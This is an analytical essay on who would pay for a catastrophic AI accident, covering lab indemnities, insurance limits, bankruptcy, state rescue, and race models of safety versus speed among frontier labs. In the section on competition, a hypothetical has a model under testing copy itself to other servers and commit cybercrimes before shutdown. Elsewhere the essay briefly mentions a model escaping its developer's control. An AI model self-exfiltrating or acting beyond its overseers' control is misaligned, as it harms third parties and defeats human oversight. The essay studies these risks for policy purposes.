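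Contracts can shift the loss again through indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's loss. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which it disclosed in its S-1, the document an American company must file before it first sells shares to the public. If an indemnity covers the claim, a business customer that loses a lawsuit over the model can pass the whole award back to the lab. Indemnities in this industry mainly concern copyright, a much narrower risk than a failed power grid. An uncapped indemnity is also limited by the lab's ability to pay, so after a very large loss the customer could be left with a claim against a bankrupt company.

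### Bills that would change the rules

Legislators have proposed both lighter and heavier liability. Wired reported in April 2026 that OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would shield frontier developers from liability for "critical harms". These include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The bill would protect a developer that had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published reports on safety, security and transparency.

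The bill would limit liability for the losses that labs have the least reason to prevent. Once the harm was large enough, a lab would owe no damages for ordinary carelessness, so it could owe more for an accident that injured ninety people than for one that injured a thousand. Supporters can fairly answer that published safety reports are useful and that a single national or state standard is easier to follow than the verdicts of many juries, but neither benefit requires limiting liability for catastrophic harm.

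In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would give developers a narrower immunity for errors that arise when professionals such as doctors use AI to serve their clients. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced three months later, would instead apply product liability to AI systems.

### What insurance would pay

Anthropic warns investors in its S-1 that individual insurers, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies have a legal reason to list every conceivable danger in an S-1, since shareholders may sue over an omission. But Sellers reports that insurance did not fully cover Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate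 libraries. The power-grid loss would be more than eighty times as large as that settlement.

The known figures for other labs are small too. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million in insurance cover for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy thought the true amount was much lower. Even $300 million is only about 0.24% of $125 billion.

Insurers have also been withdrawing from AI risk elsewhere. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability policies. According to the Financial Times, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators in 2025 for permission to use AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them at that time. Berkley's proposed wording would bar claims over almost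 any use of AI. These policies mostly cover companies that use AI, so a hospital or utility may have no insurance for a failure that began with a lab's model. Lloyd's of London has also required its insurers since 2023 to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks from their cyber policies. If the grid attackers worked for a government, that exclusion could also apply.

Offshore oil gives an idea of how much liability cover insurers will sell for rare disasters. After the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, Congress considered making drillers carry far more insurance. According to ProgramBusiness' *Hartwig speaks to congressional panel*, Robert Hartwig testified that a driller could usually buy about $1 billion of third-party cover, or perhaps $1.5 billion, and that insurers could not provide $10 billion. Energy insurers worldwide collected at most $3 billion a year in premiums. Hartwig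 led an institute funded by insurers, who had an interest in resisting the requirement. Still, insurers that together collect $3 billion a year can't easily promise $10 billion to each of several drillers.

The insurance industry has far more capital than that, but one company's capital doesn't pay another's claims. *Can insurers pay for the "big one"?* (2002), an analysis of American property and liability insurers, shows that the industry's capacity is greatest when every insurer's losses are perfectly correlated with the industry's. Suppose two insurers have $50 each and a disaster costs $80. They can pay all of it if they share the loss equally, but victims get only $50 if it all falls on one insurer. Reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, spreads losses across companies, but only if reinsurers agree in advance to cover the risk.

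Insurers also worry that one faulty model could harm thousands of policyholders at once. Car insurers stay solvent because most drivers don't crash on the same day. But customers who use the same model are exposed to the same flaws, so insuring more of them does little to spread the risk.

A catastrophe can reduce the supply of insurance just as demand for it rises. The Federalist Society's *Should the Federal Government Backstop Insurance Industry Terrorism Coverage?* reports that early estimates of insured losses from the September 11, 2001 attacks were about $15 billion, and later ones were $30 billion to $50 billion or more. The costliest earlier event, Hurricane Andrew, had cost about $20 billion, adjusted for inflation. Insurers paid, then began excluding terrorism from new policies, and in 2002 Congress agreed to share future losses with them. Insurers might likewise be able to pay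 for one AI catastrophe of that size but then refuse to cover another.

### What a lab could pay

Anthropic has far more money than the lab in the earlier example, which could lose $100 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the accounts as showing $131 billion on hand. The company then received about $91.6 billion from selling shares to the public in November, plus $26.0 billion from a private sale to seven technology companies (Anthropic, 2026). That comes to about $249 billion in cash, enough to pay for the damage from Hurricane Katrina twice if Anthropic had no other bills. The total doesn't subtract the costs of the sale or whatever the company has spent since.

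Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so that is about twelve years of sales at that rate. A growing company can plan to meet such commitments out of future revenue, but it may not have that revenue after causing a catastrophe.

If the lab went bankrupt and cancelled its contracts, its suppliers could claim damages. In an American bankruptcy, those claims generally rank equally with the claims of injured strangers, and lenders with collateral come ahead of both. Suppose suppliers resell half of the promised computing power and claim $400 billion for the rest, while victims of the blackout hold judgments for the full $125 billion. The lab's $249 billion in cash would then have to cover $525 billion of claims. Everyone would get about 47 cents on the dollar. Victims would receive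 $59 billion, less than half of what they were owed, even though the lab had nearly twice the cash needed to pay them in full.

That outcome assumes the business collapses. If customers stay, the lab can keep its contracts and pay victims by borrowing or selling new shares. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, reports that the November sale valued the company at $1.5 trillion. About $249 billion of that is cash. Investors valued the rest, mainly the prospect of future profits, at about $1.25 trillion. The most Anthropic could pay depends on how much of that value survives.

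| Value of the business that the catastrophe destroys | Most that Anthropic could pay |
|---|---|
| None | $1.5 trillion |
| Half | about $875 billion |
| 90% | about $375 billion |
| All | about $249 billion, less suppliers' claims |

Anthropic would therefore become judgment-proof at a loss of anywhere from less than $125 billion to $1.5 trillion, depending on how its customers, regulators and investors react. No lab could pay for a loss as large as the pandemic's $16 trillion. The upper figure is also unstable. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026 and $1.5 trillion on 18 November, and that its valuation briefly rose above $2 trillion the next day.

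Companies responsible for earlier disasters have differed in their ability to pay. BP's costs from the Deepwater Horizon spill eventually came to about $65 billion. Its shares lost about half their value within weeks, but its other oil fields kept earning money and it paid over many years. The Californian utility PG&E faced more than $30 billion of claims after its equipment started wildfires, and filed for bankruptcy in January 2019. It agreed to give fire victims $13.5 billion, half of it in PG&E shares, so their compensation depended partly on the company's recovery.

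Google DeepMind is closer to BP's position. Its parent, Alphabet, made more than $100 billion in profit in 2025, mostly from advertising, and people would presumably keep searching the web after an AI accident. Alphabet could probably pay for a loss the size of Hurricane Katrina's, and perhaps one several times larger, without failing. But its owners would bear that cost only if the liability fell on a company that held the valuable assets. A parent is not normally responsible for its subsidiary's debts, so a corporate group could in principle put its riskiest models in a subsidiary with very little money.

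OpenAI depends much more on AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) puts OpenAI's latest private valuation target at $1.25 trillion, which is a price it hopes for rather than money it holds. SpaceX, which bought the lab xAI in February 2026, could also draw on its rocket and satellite businesses. A small company that releases an open-weight model could be unable to pay a judgment of even a few million dollars.

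None of these companies has to publish an estimate of the harm it might do to the public. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's filing and 38 in SpaceX's, but securities law requires these disclosures for shareholders' benefit. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus, written for the public.

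### What the owners could lose

Only the money that owners would lose gives them a reason to be careful, and that amount can be larger than what victims receive. If a catastrophe destroyed Anthropic's business, shareholders would lose $1.5 trillion, but victims might collect less than $249 billion. The rest of the value would disappear or pass to rivals.

This weakens the case that large labs have too little at stake. In the earlier example, a $2 billion safeguard cut the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe by half a percentage point, and a lab would buy it voluntarily only if it had at least $400 billion at stake. Owners who expected to lose $1.5 trillion in a catastrophe would value the safeguard at $7.5 billion, so they would buy it. In Keeley's account, franchise value restrained banks in the same way.

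However, the owners have a financial reason to pay for the safeguard only if they think a catastrophe is likely enough to ruin the company. If half of all such catastrophes would never be traced to the lab, the safeguard is worth $3.75 billion to them, which is still more than the $2 billion it costs. If the chance of ruin is below about 27%, they would do better to skip it. An engineered epidemic whose origin nobody can establish might cost the responsible lab very little, whereas a model that visibly escaped its developer's control could ruin the company within a week.

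A lab's own precautions also protect only part of its value. Ortutay reports that Anthropic warned investors its business could be harmed by a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI. If a rival's accident can wipe out a careful lab's profits, that lab has less to gain from preventing its own accidents. After such an accident, every lab would find it hard to raise money at the same time, including the one that owed damages.

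### How far labs resemble insured banks

Limited liability lets a lab's owners leave the people they injure with any losses the lab can't cover. This gives the owners an option much like the one Merton priced for banks, though the comparison is otherwise less exact.

| | Insured bank | Frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
| Main source of funds | Depositors | Shareholders |
| Who bears losses beyond its assets | Deposit insurer | Victims, and perhaps taxpayers |
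| State guarantee | Written into law | None in law |
| Charge for the protection | Insurance premium | None |
| Who steps in at insolvency | A regulator with power to seize it | An ordinary bankruptcy court |

Funding matters most for the remedy, because replacing debt with the owners' money can eliminate a bank's moral hazard but only reduce a lab's. If owners supplied all of a bank's money, they would bear every loss, because a bank can't lose more on its loans than it has lent. Shareholders already supply most of a lab's money, but a lab can still cause other people losses many times greater than what it owns. If a lab's business collapsed and it had $249 billion in cash and no other debts, it would leave $751 billion of a $1 trillion damages bill unpaid.

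A reckless lab also cannot grow by attracting insured depositors, as the thrifts did. Its suppliers and lenders stand to lose money if it fails, so they have some reason to monitor it. But they will mostly watch for ordinary commercial failure, which is far more likely than a catastrophe. Several suppliers are also shareholders. Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and four other companies bought the $26.0 billion of Anthropic's shares in the private sale, and they profit when Anthropic buys more computing power.

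Control is unusual at Anthropic too. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the general vote, and a trust can elect a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects. This might make it more careful than it would be if it had only its owners' money to protect. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, not outsiders whom the company injures.

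### Would the state come to the rescue?

The state could pay victims, keep a lab's services running, or protect its investors. Payments to victims do little to encourage recklessness if the lab has already lost everything. A government could take over a failed lab and leave its shareholders with nothing, and Nolan lists possible nationalisation among the political risks in Anthropic's filing. Only a rescue that spares investors some of their losses makes a gamble more attractive to them, as deposit insurance did for bank owners.

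In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke at a Wall Street Journal event of a government "backstop" that could help finance the company's spending on computing power, which then stood at about $1.4 trillion in commitments. She soon withdrew the remark. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres and that taxpayers should not rescue companies from bad decisions. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout and said that the country had at least five major frontier companies, so others would replace any that failed.

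That exchange concerned a company that overbuilds and runs out of money. Altman has given a different answer about catastrophes. In an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, he said he expected the government to end up as the "insurer of last resort" for AI. He later explained that he meant disasters too large for anyone else to handle, such as an AI-assisted attack on critical infrastructure, and that he did not want the government to write insurance policies for AI companies. His prediction is plausible, since few governments would leave millions of people without power because the responsible company was bankrupt. The head of a leading lab thus expects the public to bear the largest losses, although no lab pays a premium for that protection.

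A government's denial in calm times that it would bail out an AI lab is weak evidence of what it would do in a crisis. Eleven days after the attacks of September 11, Congress gave airlines $5 billion in cash and offered $10 billion in loan guarantees. The same law limited the airlines' liability for the attacks to their insurance cover and created a public fund for victims, who gave up most of their rights to sue if they used it. The airlines had not carried out the attacks, and Congress may be less generous to a company whose own product went wrong. But if criminals had misused a lab's model, the lab would describe itself as a victim too, like the airlines.

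The government looks more likely to rescue a lab that it depends on. But Nolan reports that President Trump directed federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, and that the Pentagon designated the company a security risk after it refused to allow certain military and surveillance uses. Anthropic's investors can hardly assume that the same administration would rescue them. They might have more reason to expect help from its suppliers, which could lose much of the $800 billion in promised orders if the company closed.

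The most dangerous moment might come after a loss that nearly ruins a lab without closing it. A lab with $249 billion in cash and $240 billion in probable damages would be in much the same position as an insolvent thrift while the lawsuits were pending. Its owners could hope to recover their losses by releasing a more powerful model early, and if that model caused a second catastrophe, they would have little money left to pay for the damage. Bank regulators can now seize a failing bank before its owners take a similar gamble, but an ordinary bankruptcy court usually leaves a company's managers in charge.

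## In theory, does competition reward the lab that takes more tail risk?

Competition rewards a lab for preventing accidents that harm its customers, but not for preventing accidents that harm third parties. Protecting third parties takes money and time, so competition can make a lab's models safer for customers but more dangerous for everyone else.

Trout gives an example of a large accident of each kind. In the product accident, a coding agent introduces a bug into a customer's main technology platform and causes widespread shutdowns. In the third-party accident, a model that its developer is still testing copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. No customer was using that model, so none could have taken their business elsewhere. The two kinds can overlap, because the broken platform's users also suffer, though they never dealt with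 the lab.

### Safety that customers pay for

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) shows how competition can raise safety. In the paper's setup, one company supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. The supplier chooses how much safety training to give the model. Each agency then negotiates a fee, decides whether to add training of its own, and chooses how much to sell. If its chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses money through fines or a damaged reputation.

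An agency whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes has lower costs than its rivals and can take business from them. Part of its gain is their loss, so competing agencies spend more on safety than they would if they chose a level together to maximise their joint profit. In Tsoy's model, an agency's own gain from lower costs exceeds the industry's gain by a factor of

(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ),

where *m* is the number of agencies and *γ*, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their services are. With three agencies and a *γ* of 0.5, the factor is 1.67. If doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents, each agency then uses about 29% more data than would be best for the industry's profits.

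Stronger competition doesn't always raise the total, because it also reduces each agency's profits and so its reward for investing. The supplier may also spend too little, since bargaining gives it only part of the value its training creates for the agencies.

The agencies invest in safety only because accidents cost them money. If an accident harms strangers who never learn which agency was responsible, the agency loses nothing, and Tsoy's formula gives zero safety spending no matter how strong the competition is. Tsoy deliberately limits the model to lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risk.

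The results are more mixed in the wider research that Trout reviews. Companies provide too little safety when customers can't judge it, but can provide too much when their products are close substitutes. Safety research is also largely a fixed cost that a company pays before it sells anything, so a company with a smaller market share earns less back on it.

In the simplest models of accidents affecting third parties, competition does no harm as long as courts make companies pay for the damage. Competition can reduce care when rivals can copy a company's safety research, or when other research earns a better return. The evidence is thin. One study found that companies in more concentrated industries invested more in pollution control, but later work contradicted it. So the economics of ordinary accidents gives only weak support to the idea that competition itself makes companies reckless.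 The argument about AI labs relies more heavily on the reward for being first.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that later work builds on. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

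A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε/μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by *ε* if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n* when there are *n* equal teams. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

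se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

With *μ* at 1, two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five bitter rivals, it is 80%. If the two rivals mind losing only half as much, they choose complete safety. When the two bitter rivals know each other's capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a team with a narrow lead would lose it by being careful.

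This model includes only the racing teams. In a disaster, each team loses everything it could have won, yet the teams still accept a high chance of disaster because only one of them can win and safety always slows them down. Harm to people outside the race, which the teams would not bear, would add to these losses.

How well this model describes the labs depends on *e*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all kept selling models after a rival released a better one, so *e* is presumably well below 1 for an ordinary release. It would be closer to 1 for a system that could improve itself so quickly that nobody caught up. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the same model to examine a remedy that would change the prize, in which companies promise in advance to share extreme profits.

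*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI's arrival. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

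When the number of firms exceeds a critical threshold, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm takes part because the others are racing and a catastrophe would hit it anyway. Extra resources always bring AGI closer, but below the same threshold they can also make it safer, because each firm can put more into both speed and safety.

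In theory, more labs can be safer than fewer. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who compete through an activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. In that model, the danger arises once there are two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. Armstrong and colleagues also found an exception to their own rule. If skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, five teams can be safer than two, because the winner is then likely to be a strong team that didn't need to take risks to win.

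### When a disaster would ruin every lab

One might expect labs to hold back if a disaster would ruin them along with everyone else. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this hope fails once a race is under way. Two players, which could be countries or companies, each decide whether to deploy AGI first. The leader pays an investment cost *I* and wins most of a prize *V*, while the follower gets a share *S* of it. The AI is safe with probability *π*. If it is not, both players lose *D*. Their expected payoffs are

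leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected cost of disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines. When a player compares leading with following, it cancels out.

In an illustrative example, the owners of two labs would each lose $1.5 trillion in a disaster. Deployment costs $50 billion, the AI has a 90% chance of being safe, and the winner takes the whole $150 billion prize. The lab that deploys first loses $65 billion on average, and the lab that lets its rival go first loses $150 billion. So each lab prefers to deploy first, although both would be better off if neither did. Tan calls the range of prizes that creates this situation the "suicide region", and here it runs from about $56 billion to $222 billion. Making the disaster ten times as costly doesn't change the labs' preference for going first, because it is still $85 billion better than following.

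The result depends on Tan's assumption that the rival will certainly deploy if the lab waits. If the rival would instead deploy with probability *q*, waiting costs $150 billion × *q* on average, so the lab does better to wait whenever *q* is below 43%. The better choice now depends on the size of the disaster. If each lab stood to lose $15 trillion, the threshold would rise to 94%. Tan contrasts the paper with work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who modelled the choice before a race begins and found that mutual restraint can be stable if the loss from disaster exceeds the advantage of being first.

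*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI and can change speed at any time in response to each other. Progress raises a firm's own profit and lowers its rival's. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of research on controlling AI, rises at a steady rate. There is no risk while both firms are below the threshold, but once the more advanced firm passes it, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms can "race" at full speed or "pace" themselves by staying level with the threshold.

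Suppose a firm at full speed raises its own profit at a rate of 40% a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 30%, while the safety threshold rises at half of full speed. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow by an extra 5 percentage points a year, half the difference between 40 and 30. If its rival is already racing, a firm gains 20 points by racing too, half of 40. In the simplest version of the model, where the risk above the threshold is constant, those two figures are the boundaries.

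| Yearly risk of disaster above the threshold | What self-interested firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Race |
| 5% to 20% | Race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 20% | Pace, if they start level with the threshold |

In the middle range, both firms would rather pace, and each can keep pacing if it expects a breach to set off a race. This works only if they detect breaches soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a model and revealing it, during which a firm can secretly build a lead. With the figures above, a discount rate of 15% and a 6% risk, pacing fails if a firm can hide its progress for more than about eight months. At a 10% risk, pacing can continue with a delay of up to about 40 months.

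These firms can restrain themselves without a government only when the danger is large. At a tail risk of 1% a year, shown in the top row of the table, even two firms that trusted each other completely would choose to race, because they would expect racing to make them richer. That calculation leaves out the public's losses, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they took social losses into account. In this example, if owners lost five times their company's value in a disaster, a 1% risk would deter them as much as a 5% risk does when they lose only the company. But limited liability caps their loss at the value of the company, and the model already assumes that they lose all of it.

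### How much is unpaid harm, and how much is the prize?

The distinction matters because a rule that makes labs put more money at stake addresses harm they would otherwise not pay for, but does not directly change the reward for being first. Gan (2026) tries to measure the two separately in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

In the model, three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. The model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human experts in every field. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the future value of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, one lab wins a commercial prize equal to half the industry's value, and labs that arrive earlier have better odds. A lab a year ahead of two tied rivals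 has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three are tied.

Gan asks how much safer one more month of delay would have to make the world before a lab accepted it. The answer, which Gan calls a hurdle, is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds, and *π* here is the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's numbers this comes to 8.3% a month, which means that a month's delay must reduce the cumulative hazard, a measure of total danger, by 0.083. Three labs acting together would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.0025.

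Ordinary impatience for future profits accounts for 0.25 percentage points of the hurdle. Another 0.5 points arise because each lab ignores the danger its research creates for the other two, and the remaining 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize.

That last figure comes from Gan's assumption that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, rather than from observation. Gan then made the contest strong enough to produce that behaviour. The effect on the chance of catastrophe is more informative. Gan calculates it for two levels of danger, one taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and one much lower.

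| Chance of catastrophe | High-danger case | Lower-danger case |
|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 75% | 25% |
| Labs race, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 12% | about 10% |
| Labs race for the prize, but each counts all the danger its own research adds | 33% | about 8% |
| One rule sets the same speed for all | 6% | 4% |

Removing the contest helps more than making labs count the full danger in the high-danger case, but less in the lower-danger case. Either change alone removes much of the difference between racing and a common rule, because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger weighs every private benefit of speed, including a better chance at the prize, three times as heavily against that danger. Averaging over the order in which the forces are removed, Gan attributes 65% of the difference to the contest in the high-danger case and 44%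 in the lower-danger case.

The trend matters more here than either percentage, since a tail risk is by definition far below 25%. Gan reports that the model can't reproduce the assumed racing speed when the danger is below about 12%, probably because impatience and ignored danger are then enough to make labs go that fast without any contest. In Gan's model, as in Fudenberg and Koh's, the prize seems to be the main problem when the danger is great, while harm that labs leave out of their calculations matters more when the danger is small.

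Even so, Gan's figures understate the risk that labs impose on others, because the model counts only the risk to other labs' profits. It leaves out losses to everyone else, both when the labs race and when they coordinate.

The model also exaggerates how willing labs would be to wait. Under the common rule, they cut capability research to 0.06% of their computing power and take 69 months to get through a period that would last 18 months in a race. Real labs would be very unlikely to agree to that. Labs in the model accept it because they discount the future at only 3% a year, so waiting another 51 months reduces their future value by about 12%, and because the model leaves out the revenue they earn along the way. When Gan limits the delay to a year, the common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 47%.

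A lab that slows down alone achieves less than a common rule would. If one of the three labs adopts the coordinated speed, its rivals reduce their research from 50% of computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Rules about safety spending also have a limited effect, because labs respond by going faster. Raising every lab's safety spending from 5% to 25% of computing power leaves a 54% chance of catastrophe, compared with 4% if a common rule also set their speed. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to do little to slow the labs. Six AI and chip companies agreed in the September 2026 accord to safety controls and audits, but not to a limit on speed.

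Labs could end the contest by all publishing their capability findings immediately, so that none could get ahead. In the model, they then slow to the coordinated pace voluntarily. Gan notes that in practice releases are delayed and that foreign rivals would also read the findings.

A financial rule can't remove the prize, but a large enough bill can outweigh it. Suppose that in Armstrong and colleagues' race, a team that causes a disaster must also pay a bill *L*, measured as a fraction of the prize. The equilibrium level of safety becomes

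s = [L + μ(1 + L)/n] / (e + L), again up to a maximum of 1.

For the two bitter rivals, a bill worth half the prize raises safety from 0.5 to 0.83 and cuts the chance of disaster from 50% to 17%. A bill as large as the prize makes both choose complete safety. Tan similarly finds that a private penalty of 2*D* on the leader, perhaps posted in advance, stops deployments that would leave the two players worse off on average.

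In both cases the penalty must grow with what is at stake. In the example of two labs that could each lose $1.5 trillion, Tan's penalty would be $3 trillion, which covers only the labs' own losses and not the rest of the world's. A lab hoping to win a prize much larger than its present wealth can't post an equally large sum, and Tan warns that it might rationally forfeit whatever it had posted in exchange for lasting dominance. Tan's other remedy is to share the prize. In the same example, the follower would have to receive about 43% of the prize for the leader to wait as long as the two labs' joint interest requires.

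So having money at stake should work best against the ordinary temptation to skip a safeguard to save a few billion dollars or gain a few months of sales. It is weakest in a final sprint for a prize worth far more than everything the lab owns.

### What might make a lab hold back

A lab's owners lose its future profits if it fails. The prospect of such a loss, known as the loss of franchise value, once helped keep banks cautious. Trout draws on a model by Evans and Gilpatric in which a company can fail either by causing an accident or by earning too little. If accidents are the main threat, the company may take more care than society would want, but if low profits are the main threat, it takes less care than one would expect from its limited assets alone.

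Suppose a lab has a 1% chance each year of a ruinous catastrophe and a 10% chance of ordinary commercial failure. A safeguard that halves the risk of catastrophe saves the owners, on average, 0.5% of the company's value a year. But if its cost or the delay it causes raises the chance of commercial failure from 10% to 11%, they lose 1%. The net loss is 0.5% of the company's value, so it grows as the company becomes more valuable. Franchise value gives owners a reason to want the company to survive, but for a lab with huge spending commitments and strong rivals, survival may depend more on keeping up than on preventing a rare disaster.

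A shared reputation also has mixed effects. The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island damaged the reputation of the whole American nuclear industry, and Trout expects an equivalent AI accident to do the same to the labs. Suppose such an accident would cost each of four labs $300 billion. A lab that could prevent it would save the industry $1.2 trillion but would consider only its own $300 billion loss. The accident also wouldn't change that lab's position relative to its rivals, since they would all lose equally, much as the cost of disaster cancels out in Tan's comparison. A lab has more to fear if customers can tell who was responsible and move to a rival. The theoretical studies that Trout reviews find that reputation becomes a weaker incentive for product safety as the number of competitors grows, whether or not the companies share a reputation.

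The people who own and run a lab would also be exposed to any catastrophe it caused. For most tail risks, this gives them little extra reason for caution, because each of them would suffer a blackout or an epidemic as one person among millions. Fear of a catastrophe that threatened everyone would encourage more restraint, but only if they believed that holding back would make it less likely. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are fairly hopeful that restraint by one lab can help. According to UChicago Harris, they find that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its rivals should slow down too.

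The same fear can also make a lab hurry. In Tan's example, a lab thinks its own AI has a 92% chance of being safe and its rival's only 88%. It therefore believes that going first reduces its own expected loss from a disaster by 4% of $1.5 trillion, or $60 billion. That exceeds the $50 billion cost of deployment, so the lab would go first even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the feared disaster, and two labs can both feel it if each considers itself more careful.

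## Do labs in fact trade safety for market share?

Three leading labs have said in writing that their safeguards may depend on what their rivals do, and several have released models before publishing any safety results. Labs have also given up sales or performance to protect outsiders. No study has measured how much market share a lab gains by taking more tail risk. The evidence consists of policy documents and individual episodes, most of which have more than one explanation.

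### Anthropic's withdrawn commitment

Anthropic's main safety policy used to include a promise that did not depend on what its competitors did. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company promised not to train or release a model capable of causing a catastrophe until it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptably low. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment, under which Anthropic would pause training if its models became too capable for its safety procedures.

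Anthropic dropped the promise on 24 February 2026. Its new policy separates the measures it plans to take regardless of its rivals from stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry but will not commit to following alone. Some of its own plans used to be binding commitments and are now public goals, on which it grades its progress.

Anthropic (2026) explained the change partly by the difficulty of telling whether a model is dangerous. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company cannot confidently say that the risk is low, but passing does not prove that the risk is high. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are on sale before the results arrive. The company also blamed a political climate that favours competitiveness over safety rules, and the cost of the strictest safeguards. It cited the research organisation RAND, which considers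 security against the most capable state hackers currently impossible and thinks that achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives competition more weight. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. In February it reported that its existing safeguards had come at a reasonable cost. So the company gave up the promise because it expected competitive pressure, and its documents do not show that keeping it had already lost the company customers.

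Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as its current policy on 2 December 2026. That version retains some commitments to delay, which depend on what competitors do. The commitments apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
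| Every rival with such a model has strong safeguards | Match or exceed them, and delay until it does |
| A rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Try hard to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A rival with weak safeguards is close behind or ahead | Nothing specific, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

Anthropic's policy describes the first three situations explicitly, and the fourth is everything they don't cover. Competition should tempt a lab most in the fourth, which Anthropic may be approaching. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Because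 OpenAI and Google sell models of similar ability, Anthropic would struggle to show that no competitor will soon catch up.

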